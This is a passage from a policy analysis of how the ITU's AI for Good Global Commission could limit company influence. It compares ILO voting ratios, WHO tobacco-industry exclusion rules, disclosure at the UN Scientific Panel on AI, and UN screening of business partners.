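A new convention, a treaty that states can ratify, needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, employers have a quarter of the votes, so to block a convention they also need just over one in six government delegates to vote against it. Governments have half the votes, so to pass one they need the support of a third of the other delegates.

#### The dispute over strikes

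A group with a fixed share of votes can still refuse to cooperate. The ILO's 1948 Convention No. 87 protects the freedom to form unions and employers' associations but does not mention strikes. A committee of independent experts, which reviews how states apply ILO conventions, had concluded by 1992 that No. 87 covers strikes because it lets unions organise their own activities. Employers began to contest that reading in 1989.

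In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases about ILO Convention No. 87 or strikes in the conference committee that examines violations. The committee works from a list of cases that employers and workers agree on. Without a list, it examined no cases that year, according to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). It has since avoided the right to strike in its conclusions on the convention. The employers had a minority of the votes, but they halted the committee's work on every subject, including child labour and forced labour, without winning a vote.

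In November 2023 the Governing Body voted to ask the court whether the convention protects the right to strike. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) acknowledged a right to strike but wanted talks within the ILO to define its limits, according to IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*. On 21 May 2026 the court answered yes, by ten votes to four, but did not define the scope of the right, so the employers can still argue about most of what they say they want to negotiate. The opinion is not binding, although national courts may follow it.

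The dispute also divided governments. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) lists more than twenty states that agreed with the unions in the court proceedings, but Japan, Switzerland, Bangladesh and three others sided with the employers.

The Governing Body had decided to wait for the opinion before considering its next step, according to the ILO (2023). Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026) reports that at its November 2026 meeting it re-elected Houngbo, who has promised to strengthen the ILO's supervision of its standards. Press coverage up to early December doesn't make clear whether the Governing Body also decided anything about strikes.

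Meanwhile, the ILO's June 2026 conference produced a convention to protect people who work through digital platforms, according to *ILO Platform Workers Convention 2026 Explained* (2026), by the global union IndustriALL. Grab, whose chief executive is a commissioner, runs one of the largest such platforms in Southeast Asia.

#### The Commission's seats under the ILO's ratio

The table divides the Commission's 44 seats in the same proportions as the ILO's Governing Body. It counts the GSMA as business.

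| Group | Seats now | Seats under the ILO's ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National governments | 8 | 22 | +14 |
| Business | 28 | 11 | −17 |
| Workers | 0 | 11 | +11 |
| African Union and international organisations | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Non-profits | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Under the ILO's model, international organisations could take part without a vote and non-profits would only be consulted, so both groups would lose their seats. To keep all 28 business members, the ITU would need 56 governments and 28 worker representatives, making 112 voting members.

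If the Commission also adopted the two-thirds rule, a statement would need 30 of 44 votes. With the current membership, 15 of the 28 business members could block a statement on their own, and all 28 could pass one with two allies. Under the ILO's ratio, there would be only 11 business members, who would need four allies to block a statement and 19 to pass one. The ratio would matter much less if the Commission works by consensus, as in the EU's expert group.

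The ratio suits labour law because employers and workers both have organisations that can choose delegates. AI also affects patients, pupils and people refused a loan, and no organisation can choose delegates for all of them. The ITU could divide the 11 workers' seats among unions, consumer groups, rights groups and universities, but it would have to decide which ones. It would also lose much of its ability to collect pledges, because fewer companies would be on the commission to make them.

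### Keeping an industry out

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the strictest model. Its tobacco treaty took effect in 2005 and has more than 180 parties. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines based on the premise that the industry and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict".

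The guidelines advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulating them requires it, and in public where possible. They also advise governments to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, and to keep its employees off any committee or advisory group that sets public health policy.

The states had strong evidence when they wrote these rules. Lawsuits in the United States had forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. In 2000 a WHO inquiry used these documents to show that companies had secretly paid supposedly independent experts and tried to undermine the agency's work on tobacco.

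The rules have worked only in part. The guidelines are not binding, and campaigners who rank governments on tobacco industry interference still find interference in every country they survey. A health ministry may refuse to meet a company that the finance or trade ministry welcomes. Some governments also own the industry. China's state monopoly makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes, and officials from the agency that runs it have joined the country's delegation to the treaty's meetings.

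#### Whether AI companies resemble tobacco companies

Smoking kills up to half of the people who don't quit, and no amount of it is safe. Governments need little advice from cigarette makers on how to end it, but they do need information from AI developers, such as how often a model fails in use. Most of the Commission's business members also have no equivalent in the tobacco comparison. Pfizer and ArcelorMittal, for example, are closer to AI customers than to AI developers.

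The conduct of AI companies is a better argument for excluding them. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said the companies withheld information and supported regulation more strongly in public than in private. But no known documents show AI developers jointly hiding what they knew about deaths, as the tobacco documents showed cigarette makers doing. Until such evidence emerges, the premise of an irreconcilable conflict is too strong for the industry as a whole.

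The comparison with tobacco companies is more plausible for some products. If a developer earns more the longer a teenager talks to its companion chatbot, its interest can conflict with the child's, much as a cigarette maker's can. In June 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, raised reports of chatbots encouraging teenagers towards suicide, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Commission plans to study how reliance on generative AI affects the young. It could take evidence on this from companies that sell such chatbots but let other members write the advice.

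Applying the tobacco rules in full would end the Commission. They would remove the executives, and governments that followed the guidelines would also have to refuse the "public-private commitments" that the Commission hopes to collect.

The EU has a narrower exclusion rule for AI. In its call for experts to join a scientific panel, the European Commission (2025) required candidates to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, both when they applied and throughout their term. The panel supports the enforcement of the AI Act, so the rule prevents companies from helping to police themselves. If the ITU applied the same rule to all its commissioners, the Global Commission would lose Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as its co-chair Marc Benioff, because Salesforce sells AI agents. If the ITU applied the rule only to a small group writing advice on AI Trust,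 every executive could keep a seat on the Global Commission.

### Making interests public

The UN's Scientific Panel accepts company employees, but no more than two from the same employer, and all members must disclose conflicts of interest.

When states negotiated these rules, they readily agreed that the Panel needed protection from big technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They argued more about protecting it from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to help guide the Panel and have more say in nominating experts, which richer countries fervently opposed. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that the issue came up again when the Assembly appointed the members, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving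 an expert whom Russia had nominated.

The Panel's co-chairs told the Assembly in June that the Panel had kept its independence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, called it independent of "any company, government, or institution, even the UN itself". Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, said members had felt the pull of governments and of a field that industry largely funds, but had "held the line".

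#### The criticism of the Panel's first report

On 8 July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in Tech Policy Press that the Panel had not shown this independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). They point out that the Panel's preliminary report names its funders but not what they gave or on what conditions. The funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money came from the technology industry. The report also contains no declarations of members' interests, so readers cannot check what the members disclosed.

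Tucker and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of capture, but they find the Panel's use of evidence inconsistent. The Panel warns in its report that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, yet many of the report's statements about what AI can do rely on tests and forecasts by developers or people close to them. A complete register of members' interests would not solve that problem, because even an independent professor may have no other data to cite.

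They also complain that the report smooths over disagreements, and Ressa's account supports them. She told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Readers cannot tell from the report which members wanted stronger warnings, or about what.

In part of the article, the researchers object that the report puts advanced AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems. One of them, Virginia Dignum, took a similar position in the EU's expert group, threatening to leave unless it dropped long-term risks. She also served on the UN body that recommended creating the Panel. But someone who agrees with the Panel's priorities could still want to see its members' declarations.

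Other scientific bodies differ in how much they disclose about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts declarations in a searchable public database, and the WHO discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the Scientific Panel to publish full declarations and have a committee that can require members to withdraw from a subject. They would also pool donors' money so that no donor pays for a particular piece of work, and separate the scientists from the UN office that supports them.

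#### What the Commission's members could declare

Jensen Huang's interest in Nvidia is already well known, so declaring it would add no information. Less obvious links, such as investments between companies, matter more. Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Salesforce have invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia has also invested in Cohere and Sakana AI. Some of the companies whose rivalry is supposed to prevent capture therefore own stakes in others.

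Ministers could declare deals their governments are negotiating with other commissioners' companies, such as a new data centre or a cloud contract. The non-profits could list their donors. The ITU could publish who pays for the Commission's secretariat. The United Nations (2025) draft rules for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue required the same disclosure for voluntary contributions to those bodies.

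Disclosure only helps if somebody acts on it, usually by asking the conflicted member to withdraw from the decision. The next table shows how many companies would remain if the Commission did this on two subjects in which its members have large commercial interests.

| Subject | Companies that would withdraw | Companies among the remaining members |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of computing power | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm | 22 of 39 (56%) |
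| How far governments should intervene in AI | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Sakana AI | 21 of 38 (55%) |

Companies would still be in the majority on both, and some of those that stayed would also have an interest, though a smaller one. Salesforce, for example, sells AI agents that strict rules might affect. Withdrawal would keep the companies with the most at stake from writing the advice, but it would not give the public side control of the text.

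### Screening companies before working with them

The UN's guidelines on cooperation with business, which date from 2000 and last changed in 2015, apply before a partnership begins. They rule out companies that are complicit in human rights abuses, tolerate forced or child labour, or make landmines or cluster bombs. A partnership must not give a company an unfair advantage or imply that the UN endorses its products. Each UN body vets companies itself, and in 2017 the UN's inspectors recommended a common minimum procedure. Specialised agencies such as the ITU have their own governing bodies and can decide how closely to follow the guidelines.

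The WHO's rules, which its member states adopted in 2016, go further. Staff must investigate an organisation and weigh the risks before they agree to work with it. The WHO refuses all dealings with the tobacco and arms industries, and it keeps a public register of the outside groups it works with. It cannot use companies' money to pay for writing norms and standards. Business associations, but not individual companies, can obtain a status that lets them speak without a vote at meetings of its governing bodies.

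Money can still reach the WHO through the WHO Foundation, a separate charity that began work in 2020 to raise funds for the agency. The foundation has its own rules for accepting gifts and has taken money from companies. Researchers have criticised it for not naming many of its large donors.

Screening the Commission's members would raise some awkward cases. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran, and the ITU would have to decide whether a conviction that old still matters. It would also have to consider accusations such as the one on Birhane's slide, which linked Microsoft, Amazon and Google to war crimes. Officials who tried to remove that slide from a talk might be reluctant to rule on the accusation, and an outside reviewer could do so with less embarrassment.

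A seat on the commission may conflict with the rule against unfair advantage, because it gives Amazon and Microsoft regular contact with ministers who buy cloud services, which a smaller supplier in Nairobi or Tallinn doesn't have. The ITU could reduce the advantage by publishing what the companies tell the ministers about their services and letting other suppliers respond.

Under the WHO's rule on funding, a company could pay for a project to train teachers but not for the staff who draft advice on regulation. The Commission could easily adopt this rule because access and trust are already separate focus areas. Adopting the WHO's rule on associations would change the Commission far more, because the GSMA would be the only business member left.

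### What the ITU could add, and whether executives would still come

The AI for Good Global Commission's published documents contain very few rules that could limit company influence. The ITU is secretariat and permanent vice-chair, so companies do not run the group alone, but neither the Commission's *Strategic Overview* nor its *About Us* page has a rule on conflicts of interest, disclosure, withdrawal, screening or company funding.

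The ITU could probably add most of these rules without a vote by its member states, because it set up the Commission as its own initiative and chose whom to invite. It would need the Council's approval for any safeguard that required money from the agency's regular budget. The costs in the table are estimates based on what each rule would require of an executive.

| Safeguard | Would states have to vote? | Likely effect on executives' attendance |
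|---|---|---|
| Public register of members' interests and the secretariat's funders | No | Small. Listed companies already publish much of this. |
| Published drafts, comments and dissents | No | Small to moderate. Executives would speak more cautiously. |
| Screening before an invitation | No | Small for most, but a company that feared a public finding might decline. |
| Withdrawal from advice on one's own market | No | Moderate. Some chief executives might send a deputy. |
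| A separate group for AI Trust without AI providers | No | Moderate for AI developers, small for other companies. |
| The ILO's ratio | Not for new invitations, but yes if states were to choose the delegates | Large. Seventeen business members would lose their seats. |
| Exclusion of all companies | No | Total. |

Experience suggests that executives will accept some of these rules. Chief executives sat with rights groups on both the Broadband Commission and the US board, but neither body tested whether they would remain members if they had to sit out discussions of the subjects that mattered most to their companies.

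A public register or a separate group on trust would matter little to a chief executive who came to Geneva mainly to meet ministers. One who came to influence advice on regulation would lose much more and might stay away, but that is the kind of participation the Commission's critics fear. It would hurt the Commission more if a developer with useful evidence refused to share it without a say in the text, though the ITU could still invite that company's researchers to give evidence in public.

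The register would be the easiest to start with. The ITU could send the commissioners a form and publish the answers before they next meet, in June 2027.
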